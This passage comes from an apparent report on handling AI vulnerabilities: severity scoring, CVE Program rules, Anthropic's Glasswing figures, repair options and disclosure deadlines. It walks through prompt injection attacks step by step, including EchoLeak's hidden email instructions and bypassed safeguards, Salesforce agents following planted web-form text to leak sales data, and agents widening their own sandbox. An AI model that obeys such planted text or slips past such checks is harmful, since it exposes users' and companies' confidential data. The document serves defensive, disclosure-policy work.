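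The 200 trials may amount to fewer than 200 independent observations. Suppose the staff made 20 attempts in each of ten conversations, and something early in each conversation decided how every later attempt in it turned out. They would then have only ten independent observations, and ten clean results only put an upper limit of about 26% on the rate. If the service stores answers and reuses them for identical requests, 200 copies of a stored answer count as one observation.

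The attacker's odds also depend on whether attempts are independent. An attack might always work on 3% of accounts, perhaps those with an unusual setting, and never on the rest. Fifty tries against a single account then have a 3% chance of succeeding at least once, while one try against each of 50 accounts has a 78% chance. A vendor that tests from a single account will probably see no successes, so it should vary the accounts, languages and settings in its tests and report the results for each separately.

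An adaptive attacker is a bigger problem, because the retest measures only how well the fix stops one particular text. If the filter only recognises that text, an attacker who rewords it may get back to a 3% success rate per attempt, or 78% over 50 tries, even though the vendor's clean retest was accurate. An attacker who learns from near misses can do better. At 10% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 50 tries succeeds is more than 99%.

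Confidence intervals don't cover wordings that nobody has tried. The practical remedy is to have people who did not build the fix, including the finder, try to break the fixed product. If they fail, how strongly that supports the fix depends on their skill and how long they spent trying.

The vendor can also lower an attacker's chance of success without changing the model. If it blocks each account after ten failed attacks, an attacker with one account has a 26% chance instead of 78%, but an attacker with five accounts still has a 78% chance.

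### What severity scores leave out

Once the staff have confirmed a vulnerability, they have to decide how serious it is. A CVSS base score combines judgements of how easy the attack is and how much it would harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. The ease of the attack depends on whether it works over a network, whether it needs special conditions or an account, and whether a user has to take part.

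CVSS works well when an AI product has an ordinary software weakness, such as a model file that runs hidden code when someone opens it. It works less well for attacks on the model's behaviour. It has no field for a success rate. The nearest is attack complexity, which in most versions has only two values, low and high, so attacks that succeed 3% and 60% of the time can receive the same score. The score also leaves out harm other than loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon, but exposes no data and changes no system, scores zero.

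Scores also depend on what the vendor assumes the model can do or access in its deployment, such as sending email or opening private files. CVSS 4.0 lets assessors note effects on human safety and whether an attacker could automate the attack, but these notes don't change the score.

Microsoft announced its own severity scale for AI in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). For prompt injection, the rating depends mainly on what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to do anything. Microsoft rates an attack as Critical if it takes another user's data, or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, without that user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating is Important, one class lower. Microsoft treats an attack that only influences the model's output as a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its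 responsible AI principles.

Microsoft rates the poisoning of training data Critical if the model makes decisions about other users or generates content for them, and Low if the poisoning affects only the attacker. It rates attacks that extract information by how sensitive the information is. Copying a highly confidential model through its ordinary interface is Critical, but extracting another user's highly confidential input is only Important. This ranks Microsoft's property above its customers' secrets, though a stolen model could also expose many people at once. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, is out of scope.

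Microsoft's scale is easier to apply to AI than CVSS because it names the attacks. Like CVSS, it has no thresholds for success rates. For attacks that infer information about training data or a model, Microsoft requires the attacker to reach "sufficient" confidence but doesn't give a number.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is building a more elaborate scoring system, AIVSS, for AI agents. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates the latest draft to March. AIVSS is based on what OWASP calls the amplification principle, that an agent's abilities can act as a "force multiplier" for an ordinary weakness. The draft covers ten risks, including tool misuse, tampering with an agent's memory, and failures that spread from one agent to another.

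According to the security company Spektion, AIVSS combines the CVSS 4.0 base score of a published CVE with an agentic risk score, a threat multiplier and a factor for mitigations. The score therefore takes into account what the agent can do. But AIVSS is of little use for most jailbreaks, because they never get a CVE. Assessors can also disagree about each added factor, and nobody has yet shown that they agree more closely on AIVSS scores than on CVSS scores.

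### Decision trees instead of scores

Teams can compare vulnerabilities by score, but they can't work out from a 7.1 or a 6.8 what to do next. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed with CISA, replaces the number with a short series of questions that lead to an action. Vendors, coordinators and the organisations that install patches each use a different decision tree.

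CISA's tree has four questions:

- Are attackers already exploiting the vulnerability, or is a proof of concept public?
- Could an attacker automate the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the affected software or its information?
- How much would an attack damage the organisation's essential work or the public's well-being?

The answers lead to one of four decisions. "Track" means the organisation patches on its normal schedule, and "Track*" means it also watches more closely for changes. "Attend" means supervisors get involved and the organisation patches sooner than usual. "Act" means its leaders get involved and it patches as soon as possible.

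GCVE's *CVE-2026-9545* (2026), the record of a vulnerability in the file-transfer program curl, includes some of CISA's SSVC answers: an attacker could automate the attack, and the technical impact would be partial. For an organisation where the damage would be moderate, those answers lead to "Track" while nobody is exploiting the vulnerability and to "Attend" once attacks begin. A CVSS base score does not change when attacks begin.

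It also handles AI a little better, because its decision tree includes damage to the public's well-being. However, the tree still doesn't account for how often an attack works. An assessor also has to decide what "automate" means for an attack that succeeds on one try in thirty.

### One attack scored several ways

Wren, the invented assistant that emailed the titles of a user's private files, is a useful test case. The attacker needs an ordinary account to share a document, and the victim has to ask for a summary.

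Under CVSS 3.1, which has a simpler formula than version 4.0, the ease of attack is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.62 = 2.07. The last four numbers represent a network attack, low complexity, an ordinary account and a user who has to take part. Only titles leak, so the loss of confidentiality is low and the impact is 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41. Adding the ease of attack and the impact, then rounding up, gives 3.5, which is "low" on the CVSS scale.

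Microsoft's scale would put the same attack in the Important class, its second highest, because the attacker takes another user's data after some interaction. The table shows how the ratings change when the facts change, and its last column applies CISA's decision tree to a law firm that could not work without its files.

| Version of the attack | CVSS 3.1 base score | Microsoft's class | CISA's SSVC tree |
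|---|---|---|---|
| Titles leak when the user asks for a summary | 3.5 (low) | Important | Track |
| The files' full contents leak too | 5.7 (medium) | Important | Track |
| Titles leak with no action by the user, and the attacker can automate it | 4.3 (medium) | Critical | Attend |
| Titles leak on request, and attackers have begun to use it | 3.5 (low) | Important | Attend |

CVSS gives more weight to how much data leaks, Microsoft's scale to whether the user has to do anything, and CISA's decision tree to whether attacks have started. A vendor that promised to fix every vulnerability rated Important on Microsoft's scale within a month would have to fix the title leak in that time, but not if its promise covered only CVSS scores above 4.

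Assessors can reach different CVSS scores even for the first version. An assessor who treats the unwanted email as tampering, because Wren acted without permission, gets 4.6. One who sets attack complexity to high, because the attack worked in only 14 of 40 attempts, gets 2.6. A finder who disputes a rating should ask which judgement the vendor made differently, since the score alone won't show this.

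Some projects, such as curl, have given up on CVSS scores. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that its maintainers "basically don't believe in CVSS scoring". They rate vulnerabilities only as low, medium, high or critical, and often compare a new vulnerability with recent ones. Before October 2026, they had published only two high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021.

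AI tools tend to rate vulnerabilities much higher than that. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings of the same vulnerabilities by Claude and the software's maintainers. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two classes, and the maintainers put 51.3% there. Maintainers have some reason to play down faults in their own work, but they also know how people use it. Part of the gap may come from how people prompt the model. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told a CVE Program forum that models may do better when they judge each CVSS attribute against its definition than when they produce a score directly.

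### More reports than people can check

That forum took place online on 30 July 2026, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered for it. The CVE Program (2026) called it to hear how AI tools were changing the way people find and handle vulnerabilities. These vulnerabilities are mostly in ordinary software, but reports about AI products often go into the same queues.

Participants said the number of reports had risen sharply, in some cases tenfold or more. Many were duplicates or false positives (reports of vulnerabilities that don't exist). Some cited files and functions that weren't in the project. Obviously wrong reports are becoming rarer, but that doesn't necessarily help, because a long, well-written report can still be wrong and takes longer to refute than a badly written one.

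Duplicate reports can waste time even when they are correct. Ken Williams of Broadcom described companies that find a vulnerability themselves and then receive reports of it from outsiders months later. Small open-source projects have the least capacity to handle duplicates. Stig Palmquist, who works on security for the Perl language's software archive, asked finders for short reports with a proof of concept and, if possible, a patch.

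AI also saved some people work by reproducing problems, drafting CVE records and writing advisories. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no human changes, although people still reviewed them. His engineers can spend longer debating whether a vulnerability is exploitable than they would need to fix it. Skipping that debate and fixing the vulnerability suits a bank that updates its own systems many times a day, but not a vendor that has to retrain a model.

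Most respondents to the organisers' survey still had more work than before. But the organisers called the survey a trial run, and a forum on this subject probably attracts people with a problem to report. Nearly half of the respondents handled incoming reports, so they were the most likely to feel the increase.

Several speakers objected to the alarm. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security, in a talk titled "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", argued that the CVE list exists to name vulnerabilities and that it is growing partly because more organisations add to it. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence said that the number of published vulnerabilities is growing much faster than the number attackers use. On this view, defenders should worry about the small share of vulnerabilities that matters to them and stop treating the total as a measure of danger.

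The total has already exceeded two forecasts for the whole year. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported forecasts of 50,000 from the incident-response association FIRST and about 70,000 from Gamblin. By 9 November the total was 93,450, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

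Gamblin and Hansen are right that more CVEs need not mean more risk. Finding and fixing an old vulnerability raises the count while reducing the danger. But their argument is mainly about published vulnerabilities, and most of the strain comes earlier, when reports are checked. Someone has to read a false report to find out that it is false, and a serious one may be waiting behind it. A low rate of exploitation is reassuring for people who install patches, but it doesn't reduce the work of checking reports.

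### Letting AI companies assign CVE IDs

In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who runs CISA's vulnerability coordination branch, said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE Program. The programme has since drawn up a pilot that lets frontier AI companies assign IDs to vulnerabilities they find in other organisations' products.

The main danger is that a company with a powerful model could flood the catalogue with poor records, or bypass the people who know the software when assigning IDs. The CVE Program addresses the second problem with three rules. The AI company may not assign an ID if the product's vendor is a CNA. If the vendor's security policy names another CNA, the company must work with that CNA unless restrictive terms make this impossible. The company must also tell the vendor that it can choose which CNA to use. If the vendor is not a CNA and no other CNA has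 acted, the AI company can assign the ID and publish the record after 72 hours.

Seventy-two hours is short for a volunteer who reads project email at weekends. The rule determines who may issue the ID and does not give permission to reveal an unpatched vulnerability after three days. Companies in the pilot must also notify vendors before public disclosure and avoid exposing users to vulnerabilities with no fix. The rules would still be clearer if they specified when the 72 hours start and how the wait fits with an embargo that lasts for weeks.

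To keep up the quality of the records, the pilot requires reproducible evidence, a human check and, where feasible, a proposed fix. The company must not assign an ID if an attack is possible only in a setup that is unsupported or has no real security relevance. It should also look for duplicates. The programme recommends, but does not require, that companies use their models to supply SSVC answers with each record.

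The pilot runs for six months, after which the programme will review it and may change, extend or end it. Judging by Anthropic's experience, human validation will probably be the hardest requirement to meet at scale.

### Fixed and unfixed entries in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find vulnerabilities in important software with its Claude Mythos model. It keeps a public ledger of the vulnerabilities it has reported or plans to report in open-source projects. Until Anthropic notifies the maintainer, an entry shows only a date and a hash, a short code computed from the finding's text. After that, the entry also shows the finding's status, severity ratings and date of discovery, but the project and the details stay hidden until the disclosure window closes. When Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't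 been changed.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counted the entries in the ledger's update of 2 November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives its full breakdown:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
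| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Total | 7,349 |

VulnCheck noted that only 217 of the 37,966 vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were fixed, and called this "a staggering failure". It also found that just 15 entries had been labeled "fixed" since early September.

The 37,966 figure is a poor basis for comparison because it counts every possible vulnerability the models proposed, before anyone had checked them. It includes some that maintainers couldn't fix because nobody had reported them. About 4% of the entries that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn or merged were labeled "fixed".

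Even that figure is probably too low. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to 680 projects, of which maintainers had patched 629, or 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of figures and found that the 217 are a subset of the 629. The dashboard counts any reported vulnerability for which a fix has since come out, whether or not the maintainer replied. Its total rose from 421 in September to 629 in November, so maintainers fixed about 200 vulnerabilities in the period for which VulnCheck counted 15. The ledger's labels seem to be updated some time after the patches come out, perhaps because details of many fixed vulnerabilities are still under embargo.

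Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck also misread the duplicates, taking them as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the vulnerabilities while Anthropic waited to report them. Better evidence for VulnCheck's concern comes from Garrity, who writes its analyses and found 18 entries that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic also says in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it sees more cases of separate finders discovering the same bug, which is one of its reasons for shortening its disclosure deadlines.

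Even with these corrections, the figures show a growing backlog. By May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and maintainers had patched 97, according to a copy of the dashboard's text posted by Openwall (2026). The patched share has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of those reports are only weeks old, and maintainers will have decided that some problems are not worth fixing.

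### Who does the checking

Anthropic's other headline figure is a true positive rate of 94.2%. Outside security firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. The rate covers only a sixth of all the findings, and it includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic describes the number of patches as a more reliable measure of impact.

Of the 5,087 reports maintainers received, 3,225 came directly from Anthropic without a check by the outside firms, in some cases because maintainers had asked for all findings. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities and manually reviewed about 6,000, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In response, it launched OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed findings to projects that sign up, so maintainers hear about problems sooner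 but do the triage themselves.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the findings are real, and the evidence conflicts. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test of 97 findings rated high or critical in severity from an early version of the scanner. Penetration testers judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption software protects much of the internet, said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

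At curl, Stenberg rejected a much larger share of reports. He received 45, and of the 34 that VulnCheck could count, he rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had not yet decided on nine. He therefore rejected 19 of the 25 he had decided on, compared with one invalid finding in 97.

The two samples differ. The testers saw only findings that the scanner had ranked as high or critical, across 48 projects, while curl is one project that many people and tools have already searched. The judges also differed, since an outside tester can confirm that a program misbehaves, but a maintainer may know that nobody would ever use it that way. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, complains about AI models that try strange combinations of options until something unexpected happens. A true positive rate measured by testers will therefore tend to be higher than the one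 a maintainer sees, even if both groups work carefully.

By October 2026, curl's maintainers were getting more reports than they could handle. About ten arrived each day for a while, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October. The maintainers could not ignore the minor ones, because someone else in the CVE Program could assign an ID if curl refused. On 26 October the project began to require that finders post low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly from the start, keeping only high and critical ones private. Over the past few years, more than 90% of submissions had been below high severity.

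Stenberg hopes that more people will help check reports and improve fixes before each release. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor vulnerabilities. The policy also makes the severity rating far more important, because it now determines whether a vulnerability gets an embargo. Stenberg thinks there is little danger of finders posting a serious vulnerability in public by mistake, because they almost never understate what they have found.

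## Fixing the flaw and deciding when to publish

When curl's maintainers confirm a vulnerability, they can usually remove it by changing some code. The vendor of an AI product often has several possible repairs, but most of them leave part of the problem in place. A finder who agrees to wait for a fix before publishing therefore needs to know what the vendor will count as one.

### Five kinds of repair

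A *code patch* is the best repair when the mistake is in ordinary software, such as a function that runs hidden code when it loads a model file. Engineers can often write one within days, and a correct patch stops the attack every time. A patch can fail if it blocks only the finder's example or if customers don't install it. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a process that OpenAI proposed in October 2026 for critical flaws in widely used software. Frontier models would attack each patch before release, looking for ways around it and for related vulnerabilities.

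*Narrower permissions* limit what a model can do after an attack succeeds. Larkspur, the invented document service, could stop its assistant Wren from emailing strangers, or make Wren ask the user first. This may take only a change of settings, so it can protect users within hours. Hidden text in a document could still make Wren write a false summary, for example. Asking for confirmation also helps little if users approve every request without reading it.

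An AI agent's permissions can fail in less obvious ways. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) describes two examples from a talk by Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who contributes to OWASP's work. In some attacks, a list of approved commands helped the attacker because the agent already had permission to do everything the attacker wanted. In others, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it.

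*Filters* check what goes into the model or what comes out. A vendor that already runs one can often adjust it in a day or two without changing the model. The weakness stays in the model, so an attacker may get past the filter by rewording the text. A stricter filter will block more harmless requests.

*Retraining* changes the model itself. It can make the model resist attacks in many wordings, including some that no filter covers, but it often takes weeks or months, including testing. It usually makes an attack succeed less often rather than stopping it completely, and it can make the model worse at other tasks. Only a company with access to the weights can retrain a model, so Larkspur would have to ask the maker of Tern, the model that Wren runs on.

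*Withdrawing the feature* is the quickest and most reliable repair, provided the vendor can switch it off centrally. If Wren can't read shared documents, hidden text in them can't affect it. But all users lose the feature, including those nobody would have attacked, so the vendor will be under pressure to restore it before a better repair is ready.

Vendors can combine these measures. Larkspur might switch off email on the first day, add a filter in the first week and move to a retrained model three months later. Its users would be fairly safe after the first step, but the cause would remain until the retrained model was in place, and perhaps after that.

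### What "fixed" can mean

Vendors find prompt injection the hardest flaw to remove because language models can't reliably tell instructions from other text. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that developers can't require natural language to fit a fixed format. For example, "Please send me the contract" is both a normal sentence in an email and an instruction. The paper suggests putting markers around text from outside and telling the model never to obey anything between them. This should help, but the model still has to interpret the markers as text, and an attacker can look for wording that makes the model ignore them.

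A vendor that says it has fixed a prompt injection may therefore mean any of the following:

- The finder's exact text no longer works.
- Attacks of this kind succeed less often than before.
- The model may still obey the attacker, but the stolen data has no known way out.
- The product no longer has the access that the attacker needed.

A finder should ask which of these repairs the vendor means before agreeing that the case is closed. If the vendor has removed the access, rewording the attack won't restore it. The other repairs work only as long as attackers don't find a new wording or a new way out.

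Google's Project Zero will still track whether vulnerabilities are fixed, but its publication dates no longer depend on it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, says the team often has to contact a vendor several times to agree whether a vulnerability is fixed. This is especially difficult when the code runs on the vendor's servers and outsiders can't see it. She expects more disputes as vendors try repairs other than patches, such as temporarily disabling part of a program. The new policy avoids a lot of argument, but a vendor that repairs a flaw in a week now gets the same publication date as one that does nothing.

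### Hosted services and open weights

A vendor that hosts its own model can change it for everyone at once, so there is no period when a fix exists but most people lack it. The exception is when the vendor lets developers stay on a dated version of the model, which may keep the flaw until the vendor retires that version.

However, a hosted fix is often invisible to outsiders. A finder whose attack stops working can't tell whether the vendor has closed the hole, blocked one piece of text or updated the model for some other reason. Customers who don't know they were exposed have no reason to check whether anyone took their data. A later update can also bring the flaw back without anyone outside the company noticing. Silent fixes happen in open-source software too. Anthropic says maintainers published no advisory when they fixed some of the vulnerabilities it reported, but anyone can read the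 changed code.

A developer that has released a model's weights for download can publish a corrected version, ask download sites to remove the old one and warn the users it knows about. But old copies stay on other people's computers, and other developers may have trained the flawed model further and released the result under a new name.

An embargo therefore helps less when a model's weights are open, and how much less depends on the flaw. If the model has a backdoor, a few weeks of secrecy give companies that use the model time to switch to another or add a filter. Secrecy helps less with a jailbreak, because someone with the weights can often train the model to stop refusing anyway. The finder should still check whether the same jailbreak works on hosted models, where it could do more harm.

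### EchoLeak, from report to publication

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's email and files to answer questions. In January 2025 the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal information from it by sending the employee an email with hidden instructions for Copilot. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question, it could include confidential information in its answer in a form that made the employee's own software send it to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything. Aim named the vulnerability EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

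Reddy and Gujral describe three safeguards that failed. A classifier for detecting injected instructions missed an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers failed to catch some kinds of link. The browser loaded content only from approved sites, but one of those sites would fetch content from elsewhere. Each safeguard made the attack harder, but Aim got past them one at a time.

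Aim told Microsoft about the vulnerability in January. According to The Decoder, Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* instead reports that Microsoft had a fix ready by April but delayed it after finding more vulnerabilities. Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May. On 11 June 2025, it published an advisory and Aim published its research. Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, said the time taken was on the "very high side of something like this".

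Aim reported the flaw in January and published it 131 to 161 days later, depending on the exact day of the report. A 90-day deadline would have run out in April, or on 1 May at the latest. Aim would then have published a way to steal data from Copilot when Microsoft had at best a partial fix, and perhaps before anyone knew about the further problems. Aim was probably right to wait, but until it published, Microsoft's customers did not know about the risk and so could not decide whether to keep Copilot switched on.

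Microsoft said it had no evidence that attackers had used EchoLeak and that customers did not need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral conclude that coordinated disclosure prevented harm, which is plausible, although outsiders mostly have to take Microsoft's word for it. Reddy and Gujral also say people had largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak. The software developer Willison (2025) disagrees in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, calling EchoLeak an extended version of a leak already seen in a dozen products.

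### The same weakness twice at Salesforce

TechSpot's article on EchoLeak named Salesforce's Agentforce among the products that might have similar flaws. Agentforce lets companies use AI agents with their customer records. Less than seven weeks after Aim published its research, another company, Noma Labs, reported a flaw in Agentforce that it called ForcedLeak. According to a timeline from the security company Nudge Security, Salesforce responded in September 2025 by making its agents enforce a list of trusted web addresses. It also secured an expired address on the list.

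In June 2026 Zenity Labs reported a way around that safeguard, as part of a set of weaknesses it calls SalesBleed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes the attack. The attacker hides instructions in an enquiry sent through the web form a company provides for potential customers. When an agent later processes the enquiry, it follows the instructions, looks up confidential sales data and leaks it by a route that the trusted-address check missed. As with EchoLeak, the attack works without anyone clicking anything.

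| | EchoLeak | ForcedLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Salesforce Agentforce | Salesforce Agentforce |
| Reported | January 2025 | 28 July 2025 | June 2026 |
| Main fix | May 2025 | 8 September 2025 | 18 August 2026 |
| Published | 11 June 2025 | 25 September 2025 | 24 September 2026 |
| Days from report to publication | 131–161 | 59 | 86–115 |
| Days from fix to publication | 11–41 | 17 | 37 |

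Salesforce was faster than Microsoft, but each time its main repair closed a route through which data could leak. Agents still read text that strangers had typed into a form, and about nine months after the first repair, Zenity reported another such route.

Zenity warns that any agent is at risk if it reads outsiders' records, displays links or images, and has access to sensitive data. Willison calls a similar combination the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The vendor can remove whichever of the three the product needs least. An agent that handles enquiries has to read them, but it may not need to display images or search every account. In its test attack, Zenity requested only company names and deal sizes, but it could have requested anything the agent's search tool could reach. Narrower access would have reduced the loss however the data was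 sent out.

Meta has turned the idea into a "rule of two", which says that an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in any session without human approval. Fogel considers the rule helpful but incomplete, because researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the properties. For example, an agent that can't send data out might still delete or alter it.

### Whether deadlines make vendors faster

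Deadlines are supposed to stop vendors from delaying repairs. The best-known academic evidence is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora and colleagues, 2010), which used records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus. It estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This is good evidence that publicity speeds up repairs, but weaker evidence that deadlines do, because a vendor may react differently to a threat of publication than to publication itself.

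Project Zero's records show more directly how often vendors meet deadlines. In February 2015, Google (2015) reported that 85% of the 154 vulnerabilities fixed so far had met the 90-day deadline. Of the 73 both reported and fixed since October 2014, 95% had met it. The higher figure is weak evidence of improvement, because any flaw reported in December or later and fixed by February must have met the deadline. Willis (2020) provides better evidence, putting the share of reports fixed on time at 97.7%. Schoen (2022) reported that, of 376 vulnerabilities reported from 2019 to 2021, vendors had fixed 351 and refused to fix 14. The other 11 were still open, eight of them past the deadline.

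These rates are impressive, but Project Zero has no comparison group of similar vendors without a deadline. Almost two thirds of the 376 reports went to Microsoft, Apple and Google, which have large security teams. The flaws were also in conventional software, where a patch can remove the problem completely. The figures therefore don't show that a small AI company would repair a model in 90 days if a finder threatened to publish.

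### The case for shorter deadlines

Google and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines in November 2026. Google's Project Zero still gives vendors 90 days, but will give them 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. It has also dropped the extra 30 days it used to give customers to install a patch, so if a vendor releases a patch on the last day, the details now come out the same day.

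Both companies argue that a reported flaw is less likely to stay secret, because when one AI model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* gives a recent example. The security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Another company, Wiz, independently found the same vulnerability and a second one.

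Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each month of finding a reported flaw themselves. Over three months the chance is about 6%, so waiting is not very dangerous. At 20% a month, the three-month chance is about 49%. These monthly rates are invented, but they illustrate why a 90-day deadline could be reasonable in 2020 and risky now. However, if the vendor needs three months whatever the finder does, publishing after one month gives every attacker the flaw two months before there is a fix, so a shorter deadline helps only if it makes enough vendors work faster.

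Vendors raised this problem when Project Zero consulted them. They also feared that they would have to fix the flaws it reported before more serious flaws that had no deadline, and that some vendors would stop trying if they knew they couldn't meet the deadline. Project Zero is therefore shortening the deadline in stages.

Its reason for ending the extra 30 days applies less well to hosted AI products. Silvanovich says attackers with language models can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details gives users a "false sense of secrecy". But a vendor that changes its own servers releases no patch, so attackers can only notice that the product behaves differently and guess why.

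### When no complete fix exists

An embargo on a prompt injection may never end if it lasts until the vendor has removed the weakness. But a finder could reasonably allow more than 30 or 90 days when an attack works on many products and the vendors need to redesign what their agents are allowed to do. Publishing the method before they have done so would help attackers much more than users.

Even strict policies allow some exceptions. According to Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team has granted exceptions five times in 12 years, when a delay was likely to prevent widespread harm. They included Spectre and Meltdown, weaknesses in processor design that software updates could only partly address. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for flaws in software that is hard to deploy, such as in critical infrastructure, or flaws that require a change to a technical standard.

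The argument against a long embargo is that users can often protect themselves before the vendor fixes the flaw. For example, a company that knows its assistant follows instructions in outside email can disconnect it from the mailbox. An open-ended embargo also gives the vendor little reason to finish an expensive redesign.

The finder and vendor can resolve much of this by agreeing on a fixed date and limiting what they publish then. They could name the product, explain what an attacker could obtain and recommend safer settings, but withhold the text of the attack. Project Zero already publishes some information earlier. Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, it names the vendor and product and gives the report date and the deadline. Willis (2025) announced this as a trial, and the team has kept it.

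OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", but the risk depends on the product. Attackers are already examining Copilot, so they learn little from hearing that it has an unspecified flaw. They could learn much more from the same announcement about a small library in which only one function reads outside files.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's outbound policies

AI companies also have to decide when to publish flaws that their models find in other people's software. In June 2025 OpenAI left its timelines open. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that its models would probably find more bugs, and more complex ones, which could take longer to resolve. Anthropic later responded to the same growth in discoveries by choosing shorter deadlines, because it was more worried that other people would find the bugs too.

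OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) usually requires the vendor's consent before publication. OpenAI may publish without it if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor is unresponsive or unlikely to act, if the law requires it, or if disclosure is essential to protect people or the public interest. These exceptions are broad enough to cover most vendor delays, but the vendor can't tell in advance when OpenAI will use them.

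Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new deadlines for reports from 1 January 2027, while earlier reports keep the old 90-day limit.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, from January 2027 | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | None | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 |
| More time | No fixed limit | 14 days if the vendor is making progress | Rare exceptions |
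| Attackers are using the flaw | May publish without consent | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | 7 days |
| The vendor does not reply | May publish or tell a coordinator | Contacts a coordinator after 15 days and keeps the deadline | Keeps the deadline |
| Wait after a patch | Not specified | Usually 30 days before full technical details | None |

Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is, so a maintainer who rates a vulnerability medium instead of high usually gets 15 more days. Project Zero avoids this incentive to underrate flaws by ignoring severity when it sets the date. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage attackers can do with a flaw but not how likely they are to find it.

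Anthropic has had trouble keeping to its existing deadline. In June 2026 VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed 90 days without publication and another 168 that would reach that point within a month. VulnCheck also complained that the policy seemed to contradict itself. The new version could still confuse maintainers, because it doesn't define the difference between the "details" Anthropic aims to share when a patch is released and the "full technical details" it generally waits 30 days to publish. In November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days before it would publish overdue high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. Deadlines are unlikely to change vendors' behaviour if vendors see them pass without consequences.

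The shorter limits also exclude AI findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner. Anthropic has not said what deadline applies to these findings, according to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026).

For ordinary software, the evidence on deadlines supports Anthropic's approach, provided the company enforces its deadlines. OpenAI's flexibility is more useful when a flaw has no complete fix or affects many organisations. Neither company's policy mentions jailbreaks or prompt injection, so someone who finds either problem in a competitor's product has little guidance.

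OpenAI's newer plan for critical flaws, based on the two-month response to the PHP vulnerabilities, sets out who should be told first. Under the plan, maintainers first confirm the flaw and test a fix with researchers. They then give a head start to organisations that can protect many others, such as hosting companies and makers of security filters. After that they involve governments, tell a wider group of distributors and operators, and release the patch with guidance. OpenAI wants maintainers to choose the early recipients according to whom they protect, how much time they need and whether they can keep a secret. It has not set a length for the embargo and has asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long it should be.

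### What to put in an advisory

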